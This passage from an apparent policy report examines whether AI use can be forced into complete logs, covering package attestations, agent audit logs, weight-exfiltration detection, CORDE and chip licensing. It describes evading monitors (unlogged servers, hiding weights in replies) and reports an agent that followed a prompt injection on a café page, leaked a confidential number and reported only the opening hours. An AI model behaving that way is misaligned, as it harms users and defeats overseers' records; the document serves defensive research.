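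Estimates of how many packages have attestations vary widely depending on how researchers count. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in four registries, including npm and PyPI, had attestations on their latest release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but sampled only packages that release new versions regularly. PyPI (2025) counted uploads and found that 17% of those from the past year had an attestation.

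Much of PyPI's 17% is due to a default setting. From October 2024, the standard publishing tool for projects hosted on GitHub created attestations automatically for anyone who used PyPI's recommended upload method. According to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the system, roughly 20,000 projects could then publish attestations without changing anything. PyPI checks the attestations it receives but accepts packages without them.

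Trail of Bits acknowledged that attestations "have defensive properties only insofar as they're actually verified", and its design at the time did not define how an installation tool should verify one. Little seems to have changed since. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's undated *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* states that neither pip nor uv, two main installers, checks the publisher identities that a project can now record alongside its list of packages. GitHub's *A new npm audit signatures command to verify npm package integrity* (2022) announced a separate command for checking the npm registry's own signatures, so programmers have to know about the command and remember to run it.

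AI coding assistants, which now install many packages for programmers, rarely check signatures either. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) took six research software projects and made nine versions of each, some with valid signatures or attestations and others with ones from the wrong issuer. Shan then had three AI models install them in 1,920 trials, and judged their behaviour from logs of the commands they ran and the files they opened. The assistants opened a signature or similar evidence before installing in only nine trials, and never ran a command to verify anything. Requiring approval for each command or using a more expensive model made no difference. The assistants were working from local copies of six unusual projects, and Shan had asked them only to install the software, though an ordinary user would probably ask for the same thing.

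Automated release procedures also contain few checks. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI agents had made to files controlling how projects test and release software. Only 23 of these changes mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. None of the 23 removed or weakened a check, and seven added one.

### A package manager that refuses

In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's installation tool, introduced an optional rule called no-downgrade. It refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The theory is that a thief with a stolen password can't use the project's normal build. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* presents the rule as protection against compromised versions. Santos-Grueiro tested how it works in practice.

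With the rule switched on, pnpm could not install 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, or 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 failures were caused by one harmless release, a security fix for an older version of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. A maintainer had published the fix by hand in July 2023. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm treated the fix as a possible takeover. Anyone whose software depended on that release had to exempt it from the rule or do without it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had adopted the rule, and 994 of them exempted that release.

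The rule also missed most attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of these, from five incidents, because the other packages had no earlier evidence to compare the new releases with. Attackers with the same access could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding their own evidence, since the rule checks only that evidence exists, not whose it is. Refusing every release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41.

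The delay works better because it doesn't need anyone else to sign anything. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that, starting in July 2026, npm would run packages' installation scripts only if the user allows them. A tool can adopt either rule on its own. Refusing unsigned packages is much harder while most honest maintainers don't sign, because it mostly blocks their packages.

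Solarin and colleagues provide some evidence that the maintainers who sign were already the careful ones. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compared the results with the published files. Packages with provenance matched far more often than those without. But when the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the provenance information, the match rate fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from how these projects build and release software. Voluntary adoption of Cloudflare's certificates also started with people who had little to hide.

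### What made refusal work

| System | Who refuses what | Cost of non-compliance | Way round | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | The go command, by default, refuses code that doesn't match the log | The build stops | User can choose another database | Manual check up to Go 1.12, automatic since; 50 million entries by February 2026 |
| Mac notarization | macOS, by default, blocks software without Apple's stamp | Users see a warning and a blocked program | User can override the block | Voluntary for most in 2018; default rule since February 2020 |
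| Authorised invoices | Business buyers refuse invoices they can't deduct | Buyer pays more tax | Both sides hide their sales | Compulsory for the sales covered |
| São Paulo receipts | Shoppers insist on receipts, for a reward | Complaints to the tax authority | Discount for going without | Reported sales up at least 21% in four years |
| DNSSEC | Validating resolvers refuse bad signatures, but not missing ones | None for unsigned domains | None needed | About 7% of domains securely linked, 36% validation |
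| Package provenance | Standard installers don't check; pnpm refuses weaker evidence if asked | Usually none | None needed | 17% of PyPI uploads, 2.0–6.6% of packages in four registries |

Whether checking happens by default seems to matter more than how good the cryptography is. Go and npm both gave programmers a command for checking downloads by hand, but Go later built the check into the download itself. Shan concludes from the assistants' behaviour that verification has to be part of the program that runs them, because neither the model nor the approval step did it. The argument applies equally to people, who are no more likely to run an extra command when the installation works without it.

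But pnpm's experience suggests that changing a default would not be enough for packages. A default refusal lasts only if it rarely blocks honest people. Go kept such refusals rare by filling the log without package authors' help, and Apple did so by giving developers time and easier conditions. If pip now began refusing every package without an attestation, it would reject most of PyPI, and users would look for the setting that turns the check off.

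Whether someone refuses also depends on what they gain or lose by it. Apple loses little by turning away a program, because the developer usually needs Mac users more than Apple needs that program. The restaurant owner saves 160 by insisting on an invoice, and São Paulo paid its shoppers. But an internet provider that refuses gets complaints, and a programmer who enables pnpm's rule may lose access to a security fix. In both cases the refusal hurts the refuser, while the owner who didn't sign his domain or the maintainer who published by hand may not even find out about it.

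Refusal has little effect if the other party can go elsewhere. If one resolver withholds an answer, another can supply it, and a shop can make unrecorded sales as long as some customers prefer a discount to a receipt. The tax systems are the closest parallel to unlogged use of AI because they also deal with people who want to keep something off the record. They work as long as the buyer gains more from a receipt than the seller can offer him to go without one. An executive who runs a model on his own company's machines is both buyer and seller, so there is no second person to whom a government could give more reason to want a record.

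## Why is there no natural point at which to refuse unlogged AI output?

A restaurant owner insists on an invoice because he can't claim his tax deduction without one. An executive who asks a model how to seize the government needs no such document, because he can act on the answer once he has read it.

A website certificate is more like the invoice, because it is useless until a stranger's software accepts it. AI output can be useful without that acceptance, which is the main reason AI has no equivalent of the browser. This difference shows at nearly every stage between producing a certificate or an AI output and using it.

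### A forged certificate and a strategy memo

Suppose an attacker tricks a certificate authority into signing a certificate for a bank's website and keeps the certificate out of the public logs. He has succeeded so far, and so has the executive who gets a strategy memo from his private copy of the model, which keeps no logs.

But to use his certificate, the attacker has to present it to the browsers of the bank's customers, and Chrome checks for proof of logging each time. The memo goes from the company's server to the executive's own screen and is useful as soon as he understands it. He doesn't present it to anyone, so V in the earlier calculation, the value of having others accept it, is close to zero. He would have no reason to log his use even if everyone else refused unlogged memos.

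He may want to show the memo to an ally, who could in principle ask for a receipt. Browsers can demand SCTs from every public website because every certificate comes from an authority that could have obtained them. But people write most memos and have no receipts to attach, so an ally who required receipts would refuse nearly every document. To refuse only the AI-written ones, the ally would have to recognise them. Even an expert with unlimited access to a model's answers learns little about how the system produces them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that two differently built systems can give the same answers with the same probabilities. Logging doesn't change the answer, so no one can tell from a memo's text whether the server kept a record.

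A certificate stops working if anyone alters it, but the memo is still useful after somebody retypes, translates or summarises it, so the plotter loses nothing when the receipt attached to the original file disappears. Browser makers can stop trusting a fraudulent certificate once somebody finds it, but nobody can make the executive forget the plan.

Computer code is a partial exception, since some machines won't run unsigned programs. But Apple's notarization checks programs for malware, not for how they were written, so a program written by an unlogged model can be notarized as easily as one written by hand. The executive can also run any program on his own machines, and code for breaking into a military network is designed to get past the owner's checks.

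The executive still needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse his orders, but those orders look the same whether or not a model helped to draft them. Unlogged use is hardest to police when the model writes only a single memo. People have more chances to refuse when AI systems replace the staff, because an AI workforce has to send messages, move money and log in to other people's systems for months, and many of those steps need somebody's acceptance.

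### Why completeness is harder to prove than integrity

If nobody can refuse the memo, outsiders could rely on the log to learn of it afterwards only if they knew the log was complete. The cryptography that protects entries from alteration doesn't show whether any are missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that reading an AI agent's log may not be enough to check a firm's claim about the agent. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending emails, and a firm might claim that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two such emails, both with approval, and logs them. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, and its signatures and any fingerprints that outsiders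 have kept are valid in both. Someone who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict on both, although the firm's claim is true in the first and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is that they can't tell. The same proof applies when the action left out of the log is the executive's query instead of an email.

Such a claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single genuine email missing from a complete register of approvals refutes it. To confirm it, an auditor needs a record that the firm's agent doesn't write and that would show any violation, such as the log of a mail gateway through which every email must pass. Financial auditors make the same distinction between occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened, and completeness, which means that the books record every event. To test completeness, they start with evidence from outside the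 books, such as confirmations from third parties, and check that the books include each transaction. A hidden sale leaves traces with the customer and perhaps his bank, but the executive's query leaves none with anyone outside the company.

Zhao also cites a recent preprint, *Hearsay*, which introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain, which links each entry to the previous one so that later edits show, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its results match what the proof predicts.

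Designers of agent logs often don't try to ensure completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists it as an explicit non-goal. *HANSARD* (2026) attempts more, with numbered entries and independent recorders at five points, including every call to the model, but it covers only channels that have a recorder. Even protection against tampering is rare in practice, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) found any such protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

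Physical totals are another kind of outside evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer produces receipts for all its workloads and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If they do, the developer had no capacity left for a secret training run. But accounts that balance to within 0.1% in a data centre with 10,000 chips can still leave ten chips unexplained, which is far too few to train a frontier model but may be enough to write a memo.

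Electricity use is even harder to interpret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector with a power meter he fully trusts. The operator controls the machines' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, so the inspector doesn't know how much computing the machines did per unit of energy.

### What it takes to assume a complete log

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different insider threat, with a defence that depends on a complete log. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run their own copy of the model. An attacker who controls an inference server could leak the weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking replies, using the choice of words to encode a few bits at a time.

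The defence works because a second computer can nearly reproduce a model's reply. Models choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, using a starting number called the seed. In the researchers' experiments, when the model, prompt and seed were the same, tiny rounding differences left the choice of token open at only about 2% of positions. One server logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen. For a model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the replies' information. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

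If 1% of logged messages carry hidden data, a random sample of only 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the verification server samples from the log, so it can't include an unlogged message even if it checks every entry.

Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume an append-only log of every message, a single route between the inference server and the outside world, and a rule that no reply leaves the data centre without a matching prompt. An appendix discusses how the logging could fail. An attacker might send out replies without recording them, or record what the honest model would have answered while sending something else.

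To prevent this, they suggest an "inference ledger", which stores a hash of every record in a tree like those used by transparency logs. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes with a key that exists nowhere else. The inference server would check the prompts, replies and models it loads against the ledger. Other systems would keep copies of earlier hashes and periodically check that the ledger still contained them, so an attacker would have to break into many systems to rewrite the ledger.

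Most of these measures protect an entry after the device has written it. Whether the device receives every message depends on the wiring, which is controlled by the people who run the building. Assuming that it does is reasonable when the threat is an intruder on one server, because the company controls everything else and wants to catch him. It is a poor assumption when the threat is the executive, who could have a second server or cable installed.

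The scheme would also be better at stopping weights from getting out than at stopping a memo, because weights are so much larger. At the reduced rate in the terabyte example, up to 5 gigabytes a day could still be smuggled out, enough for more than 160,000 memos of 30 kilobytes each.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes giving outsiders their own record by placing taps on every cable that connects a data centre with the outside world. The taps would hash all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. Optical splitters would let the company confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The company's own network outside the building counts as the outside world, so the taps would hash the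 executive's memo on its way to his office.

This comes closer to completeness than anything the company could write about itself, but it doesn't cover machines outside the one data centre. The proposal assumes that physical monitoring will rule out hidden cables and transmitters, but doesn't work out how to do it. The taps make it hard to get results out of the data centre unrecorded, but can't prevent secret work inside it. An auditor who samples at random would probably miss the memo too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its records. A sample of that size would include one particular memo among ten million records about once in 3,000 audits.

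### Decisions that need formal acceptance

Some outputs do need an outsider's acceptance to be useful. An application for a government grant, for example, gets the applicant nothing until the agency formally awards the grant, and the rules could require a log record before the award.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a record. A public agency uses a model to help score research proposals but keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please them. The model runs inside a TEE, which produces a signed bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a fingerprint of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the scores. The agency writes the bundle to a log, for which Bicakci recommends a design like Certificate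 Transparency's. An appeals board can then check that the agency used the declared model on the proposal it received, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

The design does not call for refusing unlogged output. A human panel reads the bundle along with the proposal and makes the decision, and Bicakci describes the bundle as evidence of what the AI said, "not authorization for a final decision". An agency could go further and void any award made without a bundle. But a panel member who wanted to favour a friend could run the logged evaluation as required, then ask an unlogged model for arguments against the logged score. The bundle would still be genuine, and the appeals board would see a human reviewer disagreeing with the AI, which the design allows and expects.

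Scientific conferences could refuse more firmly, because authors depend on them for publication. Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that conferences should require a signed record that the experiment described in a paper produced its numbers. A program monitors the experiment as it runs, and an independent service signs the result with a key that the author never holds. The service also registers failed and interrupted runs, so an author can't run a monitored experiment twenty times and pass off the best result as the only one. Keita and Homan concede that this doesn't cover runs on a machine without the program, where an author could still do the other nineteen.

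Both proposals can show that a particular output has a record, but they can't rule out that unrecorded output contributed to it. They are still quite useful to a conference, because a fraudulent author has to present his false numbers to benefit from them. But a plotter can benefit from AI advice without presenting it to anyone, so nobody has an occasion to refuse it for lacking a record.

### Labels on AI-generated content

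Labels tell people where a file came from, and some places require them by law. Content Credentials are metadata in an open format, C2PA, that describe the origin and history of a picture or other media file. OpenAI uses them along with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and says such signals are helpful but don't guarantee that content is accurate or unedited. The checker described in Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* looks for both signals in those three types of media, so it doesn't help with a written plan. Neither signal proves that the user's request was logged. People also have no reason to reject files without these signals, since most photographs carry no credentials.

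Text can be watermarked. Camargo describes a method that uses a pseudorandom rule to select preferred tokens from a model's vocabulary and makes the model more likely to choose them, so software with the rule can detect their unusual frequency. Rinberg and colleagues put even the highest-capacity schemes at about one bit per block of text. A watermark could therefore show that an AI wrote a memo, but it could hardly hold a log's signature, which is commonly 512 bits long. In any case, the engineer who switched off logging for the executive can also switch off the watermark.

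China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, give third parties a role closer to the browser's by requiring them to make checks. AI services must put visible labels on generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports that platforms distributing the content must check for proper labels and add warnings where appropriate. App stores must check whether their apps contain AI services.

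So platforms, which their users don't control, check uploads for a mark, much as a browser checks certificates. But SESEC describes only a duty to warn, and the mark identifies the provider and the content, not a log entry. A regulator could have the item number point to a log entry, and platforms could then reject files whose number didn't match one. That would help against fake videos, whose makers need an audience, but it wouldn't catch the executive's memo, because he doesn't want to post it.

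The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can read. PLMJ, a law firm, explains that detection tools must keep working after people take screenshots, translate the text or remove the markings. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), however, argues that nobody can reliably track origin in AI-assisted fact-checking, where people edit the text repeatedly and the model's output varies from run to run. The duty is also lightest where the executive works. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), weaker marks may be enough for a system inside a controlled, closed environment, and some business applications may fall outside the duty.

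### Agents that must identify themselves

An AI agent that books a flight or moves money needs an airline or a bank to respond, so these firms could refuse agents whose use nobody logs. Two systems that companies proposed in 2025 would let them check agents, but neither originally required proof that anyone had logged the model's output. Web Bot Auth has automated visitors sign their requests to a website with a key, so the website can tell whose agent is calling. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to show that a customer authorised a purchase. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) had already treated identifiers and activity logs as separate measures, and an agent can have either one without the other.

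A September 2026 draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, does require logging. Under this draft, the AI Identity Management System, a server issues each permission to an agent as a token. Zhao explains that implementers must also keep tamper-evident audit records. But whoever runs the system is responsible for logging, and a service can tell from the token only that the agent has permission, not whether anyone has logged the action. The minimum record includes the action requested but omits details such as the recipient of an email.

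A teaching example that Zhao constructed suggests how logging could become a condition of delivery. A firm lets an agent email documents if a person has approved the recipient and the exact attachment. The server that issues approvals logs them, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. One day the agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the server has issued no approval. The gateway delivers the email anyway, and an auditor discovers the breach later by comparing the two logs. Zhao recommends that the gateway check for the approval before delivery. It would then refuse the email, and every document that left the firm would have an entry in the approval log. Mexico's electronic invoices work in a similar way.

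*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's actions record them. An airline or bank, for example, would sign a receipt for what the agent did and publish it, encrypted, in a transparency log. The receipt is credible because its signer is separate from the agent. The executive's memo has only one receiver, and he won't sign a receipt for it.

All these systems have trouble with agents that pass for people. In Zhao's example, the gateway's log shows a fourth email missing from the agent's log, and nobody can tell who sent it because people may have used the same account. A plotter could give an agent his own password, or take its advice and make the transfer himself. To close this gap, a bank would have to demand the same credentials from every human customer.

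### Where refusal is possible

| Point | Who could refuse | What they could demand | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | Chips, cloud hosts, anyone who holds a key to the model | A log receipt for the query, or software that provably logs it | Copies on hardware without the check |
| Before the output leaves | A gateway at the edge of the data centre | A log entry for every reply | Replies read inside, hidden exits, other data centres |
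| When an action needs acceptance | Public bodies, platforms, websites, banks, mail gateways | A record attached to the decision, file or request | Advice that people act on themselves, agents using human accounts |

The people who could refuse at the last of these points are the most independent of the executive, but the memo never reaches them. It must pass the other two points, but both may be on his own company's premises, where his staff can remove a check as easily as they installed it. A refusal there would hold only if someone outside the company had built it into equipment that he can't do without. He depends on outsiders for chips, since AI companies generally buy them from manufacturers that their executives don't run.

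## Could chips refuse to run a model without a log receipt?

If AI chips refused to run a model without a log receipt, the executive would gain nothing by having an engineer set up an unlogged copy. No chip on sale appears to work this way, but engineers have built or designed most of the parts. A system from November 2026 suggests that waiting for a log need not slow a model down much.

### From request to receipt

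A server could have a small security processor between the AI chips and everything else. When a request arrives, the processor computes the request's hash, generates a random number, and sends both to a log that someone outside the company runs. The log records them and returns a signed receipt. The processor checks the signature against a public key stored in the hardware, and checks that the receipt contains the same hash and random number. It lets the chips run the model only if both checks pass.

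The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old receipt when repeating a request. Without the stored key, the executive could set up his own log and have it sign whatever he liked.

The processor could also run the model but hold back the reply until a receipt arrives, so that the log covers the reply as well as the request. But chat services usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. With a check on the finished reply, users would see nothing until the model had finished writing, while a check at the start would add only one short delay.

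The log's operator can learn almost nothing about a request from its hash. This protects honest users, but an investigator would need the request itself, and the executive could delete it. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI inference that outsiders can check, requires whoever runs the model to encrypt each request and output and post them to a data store, with a signed receipt containing the model's identity and hashes of both. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes something similar for office and home computers, where a security chip would sign a certificate for every inference. Both designs produce the record after the model has run, so they don't stop someone from running the model and posting nothing.

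The log should also sign only after it has permanently stored the entry. An SCT is a promise to record a certificate within about a day, and by then the executive would have read his memo. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures the effect of waiting for durable storage on a system that records AI policy decisions. That system is local and has no public log or outside witnesses, so by itself it would not let outsiders catch an operator who showed them a false history.

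### CORDE

CORDE seems to be the closest thing to this sequence that anyone has built and measured. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, designed it to protect users from AI providers. An AI agent can keep a user's data inside a TEE, but must send some of it out when it searches the web or calls another company's service. CORDE lets data leave only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

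The model and the agent's software run in one TEE and the log runs in another. Before the agent calls an outside service, its software sends a declaration to the log and waits for confirmation that the entry has been permanently added. Without confirmation, the data stays inside the agent's TEE. Users can check through remote attestation that the agent's software reports to the same log they will later read. Without that check, a provider could write declarations to one log and show users another, and both would look genuine.

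In one demonstration, a user gave the agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to external services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address. The agent followed the instruction, then reported only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the declaration contained the number, so the user could discover what had happened.

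Shiina and colleagues tested the system on a rented machine with an Nvidia H100 AI chip. The agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Waiting for the log to confirm an entry took about 43 milliseconds, and the average task needed between 18 and 19 confirmations. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched a declaration. When the researchers deliberately made confirmations fail, the agent's outgoing calls were not sent.

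The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but it completed the same number without CORDE, so logging didn't cause the low completion rate. However, the long tasks make the overhead look smaller than it would for short requests. A 43-millisecond wait adds about 4% to a one-second reply.

The researchers also measured the log's throughput, which levelled off near 880 commits a second on three machines. Raising the number of simultaneous senders from 64 to 256 barely changed that rate, but the time within which 95% of commits finished rose from 153 to 399 milliseconds.

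CORDE logs disclosures for the user's benefit, not every inference. An encrypted reply to the person who asked doesn't count as a disclosure, so CORDE would give the executive his memo without logging it. CORDE also assumes that the provider avoids anything users could detect, but the executive is effectively both provider and user, so there is no separate user to detect him. The refusal comes from software inside the TEE, and the H100 would run just as well without that software. CORDE's order of events, with the commit before the release, does carry over to a log of AI use, as does the evidence that this order adds little time.

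### Logging 100,000 replies a second

If a large provider sent 100,000 replies a second (about 8.6 billion a day) and each needed its own commit, it would need 114 ledgers like CORDE's, which handles 880 commits a second. A company of that size could probably afford them, but it can get the same result with far fewer commits.

The log can collect hashes for 100 milliseconds, which gives it 10,000 of them. It then hashes them together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, which transparency logs use for their fingerprints. The log commits and signs only the root, so it makes ten commits a second instead of 100,000.

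Each security processor needs proof that its request is in the tree. The log sends it the neighbouring hash at each level, and the processor uses these hashes to recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. A tree of 10,000 entries needs fourteen levels, because thirteen can hold only 8,192. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. Its size grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a tree of a million would need only 20 hashes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes the same logarithmic growth for its own log.

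Batching would make requests wait longer. A request might wait up to 100 milliseconds for its batch to close and then another 43 milliseconds for the commit, if committing a root takes as long as committing one of CORDE's entries. An independent log might also be far from the data centre, which would add network delay. CORDE's machines were all in the same cloud region, and *Notarized Agents* deliberately excluded network delay by timing its receipts against a mock log inside the same program.

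The log must also keep the individual hashes, or nobody could tell later which requests a root covers. The hashes would need about 276 gigabytes a day, which fits on a single disk, though encrypted copies of the requests and replies would need much more. Speed is not the main obstacle to requiring receipts.

### Licences that run out

A chip could also work for days without contacting anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a licence is a temporary password for a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

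*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version, intended mainly to make smuggled chips useless. Each chip needs a licence, which is a small file signed by a regulator. The file names the chip and gives a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance as it works and halts at zero unless it finds another valid licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

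Licences can reach machines that have no network connection, because someone can carry them in on physical media, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. The halt when a licence expires is also hard to block, because the chip stops unless its owner supplies a new licence. By contrast, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that an owner could intercept a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip.

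Petrie's licences control who may use a chip but don't require the use to be logged. The regulator could enforce logging by renewing a licence only after the operator hands in log entries that account for the work done under the last one. But if a licence lasts several days, the executive could obtain his memo on the first day and not lose the use of the chip until the sixth. The licences would work better against an AI workforce that has to run for months.

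Shorter licences would help, but the chip has to record which ones it has used, in memory that its owner can't reset. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last five years only if each licence covered about 18 days. The chip could instead generate a random number for the regulator to sign each time, as in the receipt sequence, but then it would need a new signature from the regulator each time it had to continue.

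| Permission covers | When an unlogged user is refused | Delay | If the log or regulator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Before the model runs | About 43 ms in CORDE's test | Service stops at once |
| A batch of requests | Before the model runs | Up to about 143 ms, plus distance | Service stops at once |
| Several days' work | At the next renewal | None while the licence lasts | Chips run until their licences expire |

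### How would a chip recognise a request?

A chip cannot easily distinguish a frontier model from a weather simulation, because the multiplications look much the same, whereas a browser can detect when a website presents a certificate. Petrie avoided this problem by counting clock cycles regardless of the type of work. He expected this to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish one type of work from another. A rule requiring log receipts would have to either recognise inference or require receipts for simulations too.

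*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a gatekeeper with more information. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips and seal both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign receipts for inference, for example to show that a company had deployed an approved model with the required safeguards.

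The hardware signs these receipts to describe what it did, whereas a log signs a receipt to confirm what it has recorded. But the guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking any operation that breaks them. One rule could require a log's receipt before a request runs.

Hardware receipts can be combined without revealing much. If three chips contributed to a result, their guarantee processors could add up the work and certify only that the total was below some limit. Compute accounting relies on such totals. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts account for 650,000 of those hours as permitted work, and the guarantee processors certify that the chips were idle for the other 70,000, no time remains for a secret project. The idle hours must be certified, because the owner could otherwise claim that any missing hours were idle.

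FlexHEGs could also avoid the recognition problem by controlling access to the model instead of inspecting the work. A developer would encrypt the model's weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them, and those devices would require a log receipt for every request. The executive couldn't decrypt the weights on any other hardware. Vinjam and Narukulla propose a similar scheme to stop customers from copying paid models. In their scheme, a licensing server checks the device's attestation and sends a decryption key that only that device's secure hardware can open.

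Of the things a chip could check, a locked model is the most like a website certificate, because it is useless until the right hardware accepts it. But the executive's company made the model and might keep an unlocked copy. To prevent that, the training chips would need the same protection, so that the weights never left them unencrypted. The flexHEG design allows this, but only if the company had the hardware in place before it trained the model.

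Some of the proposal's safeguards for chip owners would also make unlogged use possible. To limit the power of whoever issues licences, the designers suggest always letting chips work without one in clusters too small to be dangerous. They also suggest permanently approving some work, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Most chips used for inference might then need no licence, since the main concern is dangerous development. A system for logging use would have to exclude frontier models from these exemptions, because a small cluster may be enough to run one.

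### What exists and what is only proposed

The H100 already has some of the features a chip would need to require a log receipt. It can run models inside a TEE and take part in remote attestation, as CORDE's test shows. It also checks that its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, has a valid signature, and it can reject older versions. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documentation in 2024 that the H100 seemed to have the main hardware features for a basic licence check. He estimated that engineers could build a first version in three months and a more robust one in six. More than two years later, no manufacturer appears to have released such a check.

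The stronger protections are still designs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that future AI chips could include a guarantee processor, either as a separate small chip or as part of another one. Different parties might make the processor and the enclosure, so customers wouldn't have to trust a single supplier. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the next generation of chips. Each block would independently check for a signed licence and stop an essential operation if there wasn't one. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, a small addition to a chip with tens of billions.

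The tools manufacturers have started to offer concern the location of chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could reveal which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

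American lawmakers have also concentrated on smuggling. The best-known bill, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a press release from the House committee on China that describes mandatory location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the bill doesn't force manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shutdown.

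The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, supports the looser reading. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, to help reveal whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware or software, but it could also be a periodic inspection of the building. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

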